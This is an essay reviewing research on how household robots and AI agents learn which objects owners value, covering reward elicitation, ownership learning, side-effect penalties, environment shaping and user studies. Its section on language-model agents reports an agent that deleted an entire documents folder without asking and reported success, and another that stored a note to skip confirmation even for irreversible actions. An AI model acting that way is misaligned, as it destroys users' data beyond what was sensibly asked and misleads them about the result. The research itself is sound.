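A yes-or-no question can give information about amounts. Regan and Boutilier (2009) observe in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people find it extremely difficult to put exact numbers on how strongly they prefer things. So their system keeps an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each action in each state, and asks questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" Each answer raises the lower limit or lowers the upper one.

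Meanwhile, the agent uses the plan f that solves

min over f of max over g and r of (r · g − r · f),

where r · f is the total reward of plan f if the owner's rewards are r, g is any rival plan, and r ranges over all rewards that fit her answers so far. This is again minimax regret, but here it applies to the plan and not to the question.

Suppose the robot at the leaking pipe knows only that each mug is worth between 0 and 1,000 to the owner. Whichever mug it breaks, breaking the other might have been better by as much as 1,000. She then says that her father's mug is worth more than 100 to her and the shop mug less than 100. Now the robot can be sure that breaking the shop mug is better, even though it cannot tell whether the father's mug is worth 101 or 1,000. Regan and Boutilier found that very imprecise rewards were often enough to identify a good or even optimal plan, as long as the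 questions focused on the rewards that affected the choice.

The owner may still wonder what "100" means. Regan and Boutilier point out that the system can turn such a question into a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery. For example, it could ask whether she would rather lose her father's mug for certain or face a 10% chance of losing all her family photographs. If she prefers the gamble, losing the mug is more than a tenth as bad for her as losing the photographs. The question avoids money, but it is strange and rather upsetting to ask her this about her late father's mug, and people who refuse to put a price on a keepsake may well refuse this too.

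For the leaking pipe, it would be enough for the agent to ask for a comparison: "If I have to break one of these, which should it be?" The owner could answer at once, without any numbers. Regan and Boutilier mention direct comparisons between plans as an alternative to questions about limits, although their own procedure does not use them.

### Asking whose something is

Robots in shared homes may first need to find out whom to ask. Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues built Active Ownership Learning (ActOwL) for this purpose in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* (2025). GPT-4 first sorts objects into shared things, such as a refrigerator, and things that belong to one person, such as a backpack. ActOwL does not ask about shared things. For the rest, it estimates who owns what from each object's position, colour, size and shape, and from people's earlier answers.

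The robot then asks about the object with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty. If a cup is equally likely to be Ann's or Ben's, learning who owns it provides 1 bit of information. If the robot is already 90% sure it is Ann's, the answer provides only about 0.47 bits. An answer may also help with other objects, because ActOwL assumes that one person's things tend to be close together and look similar.

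Hashimoto and colleagues tested ActOwL in three settings, including a simulated home and a real laboratory. In the simulated home, which had three people and 12 objects, it grouped objects by owner more accurately than the alternatives, including asking at random, and usually finished within nine questions. In the laboratory, which had seven people and 48 objects, it usually finished within 40 questions. It was at least as accurate as a version that did not sort the objects first, and it asked fewer questions. But many of the laboratory's objects looked alike, so choosing questions by information gain was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

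In the remaining test, which used a simulated home with 20 objects, ActOwL was less accurate than the version without sorting. The language model classed boxes as shared although they had an owner, so the robot never asked about them. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as shared varies between homes and cultures.

The owner could lose her father's mug through the same mistake. An example prompt on Hashimoto and colleagues' project page has the language model judge from the words "red mug" alone whether such an object is more likely to be shared or individually owned, so two identical mugs would get the same label. If that label were "shared", the system would treat it as an answer somebody had given, and would not ask the owner the question that might have led her to mention her father. ActOwL doesn't throw anything away, but a robot that used its labels to decide what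 to discard could destroy the mug without asking her.

A designer should therefore set a strict standard for skipping questions. Suppose the time and annoyance of an unnecessary question reduce the owner's utility by 0.5, and losing a cherished mug reduces it by 500. If the robot throws away every mug it doesn't ask about, skipping the question is worthwhile only if she cherishes fewer than one in 1,000 of those mugs.

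Information gain is also a poor guide when some mistakes matter much more than others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner wants to keep a stapler, in which case removing it would do her 2 units of harm, and a 2% chance that a bundle of papers contains letters she needs, in which case removing it would do her 500. Removing either would otherwise be worth 1. Asking about the stapler yields one bit of information, while asking about the papers yields about 0.14 bits. But by the calculation in the previous section, a perfect answer is worth 0.5 for the stapler and 0.98 for the papers. A robot that maximises information would therefore ask about the stapler first, even though the answer about the papers is worth almost twice as much.

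All four methods depend on assumptions about the owner:

| Method | What the robot asks | What it assumes about the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | May I change any of these k features? | She either allows or forbids each change, and one answer implies nothing about other features |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | May I change this feature? | The same, and the robot knows how likely she is to allow each change |
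| Regan and Boutilier | Is this reward at least b? | She values each action in each state at some number and can compare it with b |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Whose is this? | Each object belongs to one person or to everybody, and answers are always accurate |

### Too many objects

Even systems that try to limit their questions can ask a lot of them. The robot in *Whose Is This?* asked roughly 28 questions about 34 objects, and without the week's record of who had used what, it needed between 32 and 33. In the same home, ActOwL asked only about 20 questions, but it identified the exact owner or owners of just 67% of the objects. A real house contains far more than 34 objects, and these questions established only ownership.

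People who tidy for somebody else often begin by asking about general preferences. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Matters*, put 28 participants into 14 pairs. One person in each pair imagined that a refrigerator was their own, and the other organised it for them, learning what they wanted only by asking. Nine of the 14 organisers started with general preferences, such as whether the owner had a preferred way of grouping things, before moving on to particular items. Two asked only where things should go. When the same pairs mixed cocktails, only two began with preferences. The study did not test which approach gave better results.

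A household robot could ask, "Is there anything in this garage you want to keep?" If the owner cherishes one object among 1,000 and remembers it, a single answer is enough. If she would recognise it only on sight, the robot could show her half of the objects, ask whether it is among them, and repeat with whichever half contains it. This would find the object in about ten questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but she would have to look through hundreds of objects in the early rounds. Neither approach would work if she had forgotten the object and could not recognise it in a pile.

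### What a truthful answer can miss

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the robot already has a suitable list of features and that the owner understands it. Suppose the robot has one feature for each sheet of paper on a desk but none for the order of the pile. It could ask whether it may move the sheets, and the owner might agree, thinking only of the sheets themselves. The robot cannot ask about their order, so it may ruin the arrangement even though she gave it permission to move them.

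The robot also needs to know which of the two mugs the owner's answer refers to after they have been moved. Suppose she says that the left one is her father's, and somebody later washes both and puts them back the other way round. Her answer was true when she gave it, but a robot that stored it as "keep the left mug" would now throw away the wrong one. The robot has to track that particular mug through every wash, or ask again.

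Answers also go out of date. The 2020 method assumes that features stay as they are unless the robot changes them, and *Whose Is This?* leaves long-term changes of ownership to future work. Changes in attachment are harder to notice, because the object may stay where it was. A woman who says in spring that a mug from her father can go might feel differently if he dies that summer. The robot could ask again before any action it can't undo, and otherwise rely on what she said last time. This would add few questions, since most household tasks don't destroy anything.

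### Do language-model agents ask before acting?

The methods above decide what to ask once the robot has a list of things it is unsure about. Agents built on language models usually have no such list, and recent tests suggest that they often don't notice when they need to ask. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, the agents phrased their questions almost perfectly but frequently failed to recognise when one was needed.

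*PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports how often computer-use agents asked simulated users for clarification. In tasks that involved finding information, only two models asked in more than 5% of cases: GPT-6 Astra in 23.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned requirements the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant. On the same tasks, runs with a question scored better than runs without one for four models and worse for five, so simply making agents ask more may not help.

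In tasks where the agent had to act, it asked questions in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review things first, mostly to get confirmation, but in only 16% when the user told it to go ahead. An owner who tells her robot to "just clear the shelf" without thinking about the mugs may therefore get few questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a separate model to decide whether an agent should ask. Its prompt allows one short question about the user's intent, and rules out repeated questions and anything the agent could look up with its tools. This saves the user's time, much as Zhang and colleagues' search for relevant features does. But because the decision is based on information gain, the method may have the same difficulty as ActOwL when a small uncertainty concerns something irreplaceable.

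A designer can instead schedule confirmations according to what is at stake. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should check an agent's work during a long task, but it counts only time. By that measure, breaking the father's mug loses only the few minutes it takes to order another. The paper suggests also counting the money, risk and emotional harm involved in redoing a step, and adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A compulsory check would work for the mugs because the robot could ask before throwing anything away, without having to tell the mugs apart.

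A clear instruction can also be a mistake. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions went from archiving a single file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking and reported success. A rule that protects only what the user has not mentioned would have allowed this, but the agent still had reason to check because the request made so little sense given what came before.

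Agents that remember earlier conversations may also apply an answer too broadly. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to delete a file they had added that morning. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to just do it. The agent then saved a note that this user preferred action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". The researchers later used a request to remove a failing step from a storage system, which could have weakened the system's access rules. Without the note, the agent acted unsafely in none of ten runs, and in the example given it asked the user to confirm. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, permission to delete one file would have left the storage step unknown, so the agent would have had to ask about it.

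## Can owners protect their things by correcting the agent or rearranging the room?

An owner whose robot never asked about her mug can still object when she sees the robot reach for it, but the robot then has to learn something from her objection. Or she can move the mug beforehand to somewhere the robot won't go, which doesn't require the robot to learn anything.

### The task first, side effects second

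Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider an agent whose side effects people discover only after deploying it. In their main example, a robot must push a box across a room as quickly as possible, and the shortest route crosses a rug, which the box dirties. The designers modelled the task well but left out the rug's cleanliness, so the robot has to learn a penalty from feedback.

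The researchers rank the task reward above this penalty, an approach called lexicographic ordering, instead of subtracting the penalty, weighted by λ, from the reward. The robot first works out how well it could do its task. Then, among the plans that come within δ, the allowed slack, of that best performance, it picks the one with the lowest penalty.

Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* gives an example in which the optimal cost is 10 and the slack is 5, so any plan costing between 10 and 15 is acceptable. The robot would take a detour around the rug that costs 14, but if the only detour costs 16, it crosses the rug no matter how much the owner minds.

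Slack has the same units as the task, so an owner can set it in extra minutes, whereas setting λ would require her to weigh minutes against dirty rugs. The ranking also lets the robot finish the job when it cannot avoid all harm, doing as little damage as the slack allows. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot instead stops when it has no safe plan.

The planner enforces the slack one step at a time. In each state, the robot may choose only actions whose expected total task reward is within (1 − γ)δ of the best available. The discounted losses over all later steps add up to at most δ, because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This rule is stricter than a limit on the whole route. With γ at 0.95 and δ at 5, no single step may lose more than 0.25, so the robot may have to reject the 14-unit detour if one of its steps loses a whole unit.

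In the shelf example, the ranking can make even a perfect penalty ineffective. The robot earns 1 for each mug it clears, so its best total is 2. Suppose it has learned a penalty of 500 for the father's mug and none for the other, and that the slack, δ, is the most task reward it may give up over the whole job. If δ is 0, the robot throws both mugs away, however large the penalty. If δ is 1, it leaves the father's mug and the owner gets her best outcome of +1.

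*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the opposite order, which puts risk before cost and so always selects the plan with the lowest risk. A robot using that order would spare the father's mug without any slack, if it had learned which mug that was. But it would also refuse to take a tiny risk with the mug for an enormous benefit. Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first because they deal only with side effects that are "undesirable, but not safety-critical", and acknowledge that the order may have to change for more serious harm.

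### How much slack does the robot need?

Once the robot has learned which actions cause side effects, it can calculate the least slack that would let it avoid them all:

1. Find the optimal expected cost of the task with every action available.
2. Remove every action that has a side effect, and find the optimal cost again.
3. If the task is now impossible, return infinity. Otherwise, return the difference between the two costs.

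If the lowest-cost route that avoids the rug has a cost of 14, the smallest slack that allows a clean route is 14 − 10 = 4. If that route has a cost of 16, the smallest slack is 6, and an owner who would accept only 5 can overrule that figure and put up with a dirty rug.

The robot will use all its slack if doing so reduces side effects even slightly. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which a slack of 50% of the optimal task value prevents every side effect, while 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3. With the larger slack, the robot gives up another 25% of the optimal task value to avoid that penalty, which many owners would not consider worthwhile. Choosing δ therefore involves the same trade-off that made λ hard to choose.

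### Six kinds of feedback

The researchers compared several ways for the robot to learn the penalty:

| Feedback | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | The robot picks situations and actions at random, and a person gives the penalty for each | People can seldom put an exact number on harm |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every action that has a side effect | Mild and severe harms get the same penalty |
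| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe side effects | The robot learns nothing about mild harms |
| Corrections | A person watches the robot, stops it when it does something unacceptable and names a better action | Somebody has to watch all the time |
| Demonstrations | A person does the whole task, and the robot treats each departure of its own plan from theirs as harmful | The robot learns nothing about places the person did not go |
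| Exploration | The robot tries actions and receives the penalties | Trying things out can do damage, unless it happens in a simulator |

Approval, corrections and demonstrations do not include a number for how bad an action is, so the robot gives every unacceptable action the same fixed penalty. Corrections and demonstrations can also mislead the robot, because it assumes every action the person did not choose is unacceptable. Someone who walks around the left side of a table may not mind if the robot goes around the right.

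The robot then trains a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict penalties for situations where it got no feedback. It plans the task again with the learned penalty as its second objective.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, each with five layouts of a 15×15 grid. In box-pushing, every action took one unit of time, and pushing the box over a surface carried a penalty of 10, 5 or 0, depending on the surface. In driving, a move cost 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle carried a penalty of 5, or 10 if it splashed a pedestrian. The robot could receive up to 7,000 pieces of simulated human feedback.

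When the robot could avoid all side effects, corrections needed the least feedback, since each one supplied an acceptable action where the robot had gone wrong. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because it gave no information about mild harms. Demonstrations did not always solve the problem even with a larger budget, but they were better than no feedback. The robot learned enough within a reasonable number of attempts whether it explored by trying a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

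The researchers also tested box-pushing layouts in which every route did some harm, with the slack set at 15% of the expected task cost. Strict approval did worse here because the robot could not tell a mild harm from a severe one and so could not choose the lesser. In the layouts with a harmless route, the calculated slack had little effect on the task cost.

The robot could learn this much because it generalised from very few features. In box-pushing, the random forest used only the type of surface and whether the robot was pushing the box, so a complaint about one square of rug applied to every square of rug in every layout. When the researchers removed the surface type from the robot's description of the world, the same complaint conflicted with approval for pushing the box over bare floor, and the robot learned less well. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the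 Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, had explicitly assumed that side effects correlate with features the agent already has.

### Choosing among the forms of feedback

No single form of feedback was best throughout, so a robot might do better to switch between them. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method that chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of answer to request. It groups similar situations into clusters and asks more about the clusters where recent feedback contradicted the robot's predictions. It then scores each form of feedback, favoring those that the person is likely to respond to, that take less effort, and that the robot has rarely used.

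In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects about as well as the alternatives or better. Combining two forms of feedback usually helped, but the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in a room full of vases. In a navigation task, avoiding harm raised the average cost of a trip from 36.1 with no learning to 49.2, though the second figure varied a lot. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2025) later tried the approach with people and a physical robot.

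In the room of vases, breaking a vase on a hard floor counted as severe and breaking one on a carpet as mild. The robot learned its penalties only from whether there was a vase and whether there was a carpet. Breaking a vase that had belonged to somebody's grandmother would have carried the same penalty as breaking any other vase on the same floor.

### What the robot learns about two mugs

The penalty in the 2022 paper includes a parameter for the user's tolerance of side effects, but that parameter doesn't reflect how much the user values a particular object. An owner who can't bear any damage would raise the penalty for both mugs.

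Suppose the owner rejects throwing away her father's mug and approves throwing away the other, and a rejection counts as a penalty of 500. Her two answers are accurate and together settle which mug can be thrown away, but the random forest can't represent the difference. It has two examples with identical features, one labelled 500 and one labelled 0, so the best it can do is predict about 250, the average, for each mug. With a slack of 1, the robot will leave one of the two mugs at random, and the owner's expected value is again −249.5. With a slack of 2, it leaves both, and she gets 0.

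Position could serve as that difference. In the experiments, the robot's state included its coordinates, but the researchers left them out when they trained the penalty model so that what it learned on one square would apply to others. A designer who put them back could protect "the mug on the left", but the protection would no longer work if somebody moved the mug.

A more basic problem is that correction comes after the harm, so a learned penalty can only prevent a repeat. If the robot dirties a rug, the owner can clean it, and the penalty may then keep it clean for years. But if the robot learns about the father's mug by destroying it, the penalty comes too late, because the mug can't be replaced.

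A correction can still save the mug if the owner stops the robot between the shelf and the bin. Suppose the robot sets out to clear both mugs while she watches, and she catches it in time with probability *h*. Her expected value is 1 − 500(1 − *h*). Even ignoring the effort of watching, *h* must be above 0.998 for her to do better than she would with a robot that leaves the shelf alone.

Saisubramanian and colleagues did not design their method for such cases. They exclude safety-critical harm and require side effects to show up immediately after the action that causes them. An owner might not look for her father's mug until months after it went into the rubbish. Each penalty must also attach to a single action. If she would mind losing both her spare keys but not either one alone, no fixed penalty per key describes what she wants.

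### How far should a correction reach?

When a person objects, the robot also has to decide which other situations the objection covers. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts a glass of water next to a laptop near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." This could mean that drinks should stay away from laptops or away from edges. If somebody moves the laptop to the middle of the table, only the first rule forbids putting the glass next to it.

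The system in *CRAFT* first checks whether it has received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical situation. If so, it follows that verdict. Otherwise it combines three predictions: one from similar past cases, one from a list of about 1,800 possible rules and one from a simple statistical model. It gives more weight to the sources whose predictions better matched earlier feedback. In simulations, this method scored higher than a memory of corrections alone, although some language-model agents with memory made fewer wrong moves while asking more questions.

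The robot's memory could put the father's mug at risk because it compares situations by how they look. If the owner let the robot throw away a shop mug on Monday and her father's identical mug stands in the same spot on Tuesday, the two scenes are nearly the same, so the robot may apply Monday's approval and throw away her father's mug too.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) takes a more promising approach for keepsakes, because spoken corrections can change which features the robot uses. In a user study, the system learned what participants wanted after a series of corrections in their own words. An owner could in principle say, "That one was my father's," and so create the feature that the random forest lacked. The robot would still need a way to recognise the mug next time.

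### Changing the room instead of the robot

Environment shaping avoids the need for such a feature. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) defines it as modest changes to the agent's surroundings that let the agent do the same task with less harm. Companies already modify buildings to help robots work. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare.

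The robot and the owner share a map of the room, and they take turns:

1. The robot plans its task for the current layout and shows the owner some sample runs.
2. The owner estimates how much harm these would do. If she can tolerate it, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, she picks the most worthwhile change from a list, assuming for the moment that the robot keeps the same plan.
4. The robot plans again for the changed room. If it can no longer do its task within its slack, the owner drops that change and tries another.

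The utility of a change ω to layout E, when the robot follows plan π, is

U(ω) = [N(π, E) − N(π, E_ω)] − C(ω),

where N is the penalty for side effects, E_ω is the layout after the change and C is the cost of making it. If the robot's plan would knock over a vase with a penalty of 5, and moving the vase costs 1, the utility of moving it is 4. The process also ends when no remaining change is worth its cost or the owner has tried them all, and she keeps the layout that did the least harm.

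Saisubramanian and Zilberstein prove that the final layout is "admissible", meaning that the robot can still do its task within the slack and causes no more harm than it did at the start. The proof assumes that the owner knows the robot's exact plan. It does not guarantee that the remaining harm will be tolerable, since the list may contain no change that reduces the harm enough at a reasonable cost.

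Some changes to the room protect an object without altering the robot's plan or hindering its task. If the robot's route depends only on where the box has to go, the owner can cover the rug with a protective sheet and the robot will push the box over it as before. The sheet protects the rug whichever route the robot takes, whereas moving a vase a metre to the left protects it only on some routes.

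In the box-pushing simulation, the owner could choose from 24 changes to a 15×15 room. Moving the vase cost 1, removing the rug cost 0.4 per unit of its area, and most other changes cost 0.2 per unit. After at most five sample runs, the procedure found a change that prevented all side effects without altering the robot's plan. This worked even in rooms where the robot could not have avoided harm by itself. Limiting the owner to three varied changes gave similar results and halved the number she had to try.

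A robot that learned from up to 500 approvals or rejections did worse than one trained with shaping. It often replaced a forbidden action with another that was just as harmful. Generalising from the feedback reduced the harm, but the robot still did not match shaping. The comparison favours shaping, because the robot's state recorded only its position and whether it was pushing the box, and because the simulated owner knew the correct penalties. But a home with a keepsake is similar, because the owner knows what matters and the robot has no feature for it.

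The driving simulation used a grid of 25×15 squares with potholes, and the road authority could fill the potholes or lower the speed limit over them. Ten sample trips were enough to prevent all side effects when the authority could consider every option, but it only reduced them when it could consider just four. The researchers also tried up to 300 cars at once. Filling one pothole then helped every driver, and nobody had to correct each car separately.

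### Putting the mug away

The owner of the two mugs can put her father's in a cupboard before the robot starts. The robot then clears the other one, and she gets her best outcome of +1, less a few seconds of effort. Rearrangement is unusually well suited to protecting value only the owner can see, because she doesn't have to mention her father or put a number on her grief, and the robot doesn't need a feature that distinguishes the mugs. It also works with any robot that stays out of the cupboard, including one that can't learn.

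The formal procedure could reject this simple solution. If the robot gets a reward of 1 per mug, taking one off the shelf reduces its best total from 2 to 1, so a slack of 0 rules the change out. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that changes don't alter the task itself. That is reasonable for a vase that stands in the way, but a keepsake may be one of the things the owner told the robot to clear. She can still move it, but the proof about the robot's performance then no longer covers her case.

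Rearranging the room requires foresight. The sample runs can show the owner that the robot will empty the shelf, but she has to notice that her father's mug is on it. If her son sets up the robot while she is away, he may watch the same runs and see nothing wrong. The woman with letters in a shoebox under her bed would have to remember, after eleven years, that they are there.

Foreseeing only some of the losses can still help the owner a great deal. Suppose a garage holds 1,000 objects, ten of them cherished, with the same values as before. If the robot clears everything, the owner gets 990 − 5,000 = −4,010. If she first takes out nine of the ten, she gets 990 − 500 = +490. That is better than leaving the garage full, but she loses the one she forgot. To be sure of finding all ten, she might have to go through the whole garage herself, which would mean doing much of the robot's work.

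Rearranging things can also create new risks. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that permanent changes may interfere with an agent's later tasks or cause new side effects, and their procedure assumes that the agent repeats a single task. For example, wrapping a mug in newspaper and putting it in a cardboard box protects it from a robot that clears shelves, but may put it in more danger when the same robot takes out the recycling.

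### Learning from what the owner moves

An owner who moves something out of the robot's way also gives the robot evidence about what she values. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) uses such changes as feedback. If a person pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge and takes a longer path, so the robot can't tell which of these changes the person wanted. In the paper's method, the robot instead repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot can infer that the laptop was the problem.

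The researchers tested this with a laptop next to a cup that the robot did not need to avoid. None of their models learned from corrections to the arm that only the laptop mattered. One model came close to the right answer when it learned from changes to the scene, while the others marked too wide an area as forbidden or failed to connect the problem with the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested whether ordinary users would give such clear ones.

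If the owner moved her father's mug out of the robot's path and left the other mug where it was, the robot would have good evidence that the first mug mattered. But the successful model describes an object by its position, its type (such as "cup" or "vase") and a few attributes that the researchers entered by hand, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. Both mugs would have the same type and attributes, so the robot would learn to avoid mugs in general.

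## What have studies with household-robot users found?

An owner may prefer to put up with some damage to avoid the effort of putting a mug in a cupboard or answering a robot's questions. Researchers have asked people about this trade-off, mostly using imaginary robots or objects the participants did not own.

### Water on the wall

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein had assumed that users mind even side effects that are not dangerous, and that they will change a room to prevent them. To check this, they recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a screening questionnaire about English and familiarity with AI, they invited 300 people over 30, whom they expected to answer more honestly than younger people. One survey covered a household robot and the other a self-driving car. The researchers discarded incomplete responses and any that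 took less than a minute, which left 180 responses to each survey.

The household robot sprayed water on a wall while cleaning the floor, and 76.66% of respondents said they would tolerate this. The mean tolerance was 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.3, so people differed widely. About half (52.22%) said the spraying would not affect their trust in the robot's abilities, and another 34.44% said it might if the problem continued.

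Most respondents (74.45%) would also accept a sheet to protect the wall, and 64.39% of those would buy one for 10 dollars if the manufacturer did not supply it. That is about 48% of all respondents. In the driving survey, 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that slows the car for potholes.

A wet wall dries, and the harm is about the same for every owner. An owner who rates her tolerance for wet walls at 4 out of 5 may still be distraught to lose her father's mug, so a designer could not use that score to decide how cautious the robot should be with her possessions. People's willingness to put up a protective sheet also does not show that they would search their shelves for keepsakes before the robot starts, because the sheet protects the whole wall and they don't have to remember which part matters.

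The driving survey hints that people are less tolerant of worse harms. 87.77% of respondents found a bumpy ride over potholes tolerable, but only 57.22% found hard braking at a stop sign tolerable. Both discomforts end with the journey. Tolerance for a permanent loss is presumably lower still, but we can't estimate how much lower from this survey.

### Damage that people watched

People may react differently when a real robot breaks something in front of them. In *Failure Is an Option*, Morales Garza (2018) tested this with 64 people and a Baxter, a large two-armed robot, in a mock grocery shop. The participants thought the study was about how well robots could pack shopping. Morales Garza had programmed the robot to bag eight items correctly and fail with three others.

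One failure damaged the groceries. For half the participants, the robot crushed a small bag of crisps, and for the other half it pushed the whole shopping bag off the table. In another, it either threw a foam potato past the participant or waved a cereal box close to them. It also struggled to pick up a box, which gave the participant a chance to help.

Participants who saw the whole bag fall trusted the robot less than those who saw it crush the crisps, with average scores of 4.87 and 5.92 out of 10 on a set of four trust questions. The first group also rated the robot as less dependable. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how severe they thought the failure was or in their answers to a single question about overall trust.

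Failures also made people less helpful. Of the 32 participants who saw the struggling robot before any other failure, 26 handed it the box, compared with 19 of the 32 who had already seen the other two failures. By the end of the experiment, 30 of the 64 participants were less willing to work with a robot than before, and two were more willing. Even so, 40 said they would accept a robot's help in everyday life.

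The groceries were props, so nobody lost anything of their own. Morales Garza mentions a domestic robot that breaks "a valued possession" as a reason to study failure, but the experiment varied the amount of damage, not what the damaged items meant to anyone. Losing a full bag of shopping would also score worse on an impact measure than losing one packet of crisps. A test of owner-specific value would have to keep the damage the same and vary the object's history.

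The thesis also describes an earlier video study by Adubor and colleagues, in which people who watched a Baxter robot drop things rated falling drinking glasses as more severe than a falling laptop, although a laptop costs far more. Broken glass can cut people nearby, and the researchers concluded that perceived severity depended more on danger to people than on damage to objects. Price was a poor guide to people's reactions here because of this concern for safety, rather than any sentimental attachment to the objects.

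None of these studies measured how people react when a robot destroys something they cherish. The nearest evidence is from Ferraro and colleagues, whose participants recalled losing a treasured possession, though no robots were involved. Researchers can't ethically destroy people's heirlooms to measure this. A safer design could follow Hood and Bloom's copying-machine study, in which children had to decide whether to risk a loved toy and no toy was destroyed. A researcher could ask adults to bring a keepsake and a duplicate, let a robot reach for each, and record how soon they stop it.

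### How much control do people want?

An owner who expects a robot to make serious mistakes may prefer to steer it herself. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people at an American university to imagine four versions of one household robot:

- a fully autonomous robot, which could also start chores without a command;
- a robot that learned chores from the user's demonstrations;
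- a robot that a hired professional steered remotely;
- a robot that the user steered remotely.

Participants rated how much control they would feel with each robot, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers' statistical model estimated ratings of 3.4 for the robot that users steered, 2.5 for the one they taught and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. Involving an outside operator or manufacturer reduced the feeling of control more than autonomy did. A robot can therefore work by itself without making its owner feel powerless, provided that she taught it what to do.

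The participants then ranked the robots for several household tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often ranked steering the robot themselves first. They overwhelmingly preferred to steer it when it had to prepare a snack for a child with allergies or fetch prescribed medicine, and they ranked the fully autonomous robot last for both. People also wanted to be more involved in a task when a robot was helping them than when a person was.

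The sample was small, young and mostly female, and nobody used a robot. None of the tasks involved a keepsake, but one participant would not trust an outside operator to water the plants unless the operator "happened to be a plant person". Yang and colleagues suggest that emotional attachment was affecting trust. Most participants saw watering plants as low-risk, so the remark is a small example of stakes that depend on the owner rather than the task.

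Clearing a shelf also sounds like a low-risk chore. If people choose a robot by how risky the task seems, the owner of the two mugs may let hers act on its own because she is thinking about clutter rather than her father. If she remembered the mug, she could steer the robot herself, but it would be easier to put the mug away.

### Teaching a robot about one's things

Questions might prompt an owner to remember. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of teaching a robot about personal objects with EgoAsk, a system in which the user wears smart glasses and the robot sees what she sees. The 18 participants, mostly undergraduates, were aged 19 to 33. Each tidied three boxes of five everyday objects in a laboratory arranged as a home.

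With one box, participants decided for themselves what to tell the robot. With another, the robot asked questions after they had finished, and with the remaining box it asked while they were tidying. The researchers varied the order, and the robot could ask at most three questions about each object. Participants rated several burdens from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning a greater burden:

| Burden | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
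|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to learn | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Across the three conditions, only the differences in keeping track and in recall were statistically significant. Eleven participants liked questions during the task best, five preferred them afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves what to teach. Some accepted interruptions because they could answer with the object in their hand, while others wanted to finish first and answer somewhere comfortable.

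The interviews suggest that an owner may not volunteer what matters most. One participant had not thought to explain which cups were for which drinks, and another said they would leave out anything that seemed self-evident. A woman who has known for years that one mug was her father's might never think to mention it. The robot's questions did not fully solve this. One participant could not tell whether the robot had stopped asking because it needed nothing more or because it had overlooked something. The woman could similarly assume from the robot's silence that it already knew to keep her mug.

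Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot's knowledge was accurate or complete, so the preference for questions during the task is evidence about comfort, not about whether the questions protected objects. The researchers also supplied all the objects and asked participants to treat them as their own, so participants could invent an owner and a storage place for a cup but had no real attachment to it.

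EgoAsk could also miss a keepsake because of how it chooses questions. It gives each possible question a score from 0 to 2 for how clearly it relates to what the user is doing and another for how useful it would be to the robot later, then multiplies the two. A question with no clear connection to the current activity scores zero, so the robot does not ask it. The robot would therefore ask about the shop mug that the owner drinks from every morning but might never ask about her father's mug, which she is afraid to use.

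Identical mugs cause a further difficulty, because EgoAsk recognises individual objects by their appearance. If it has a record of only the shop mug, it would probably match the father's mug to that record and treat the two as one object, so permission to throw out the shop mug would cover both. If it somehow had a record of each, neither would be a clearly better match. The system leaves such an object unidentified and attaches no personal knowledge to it.

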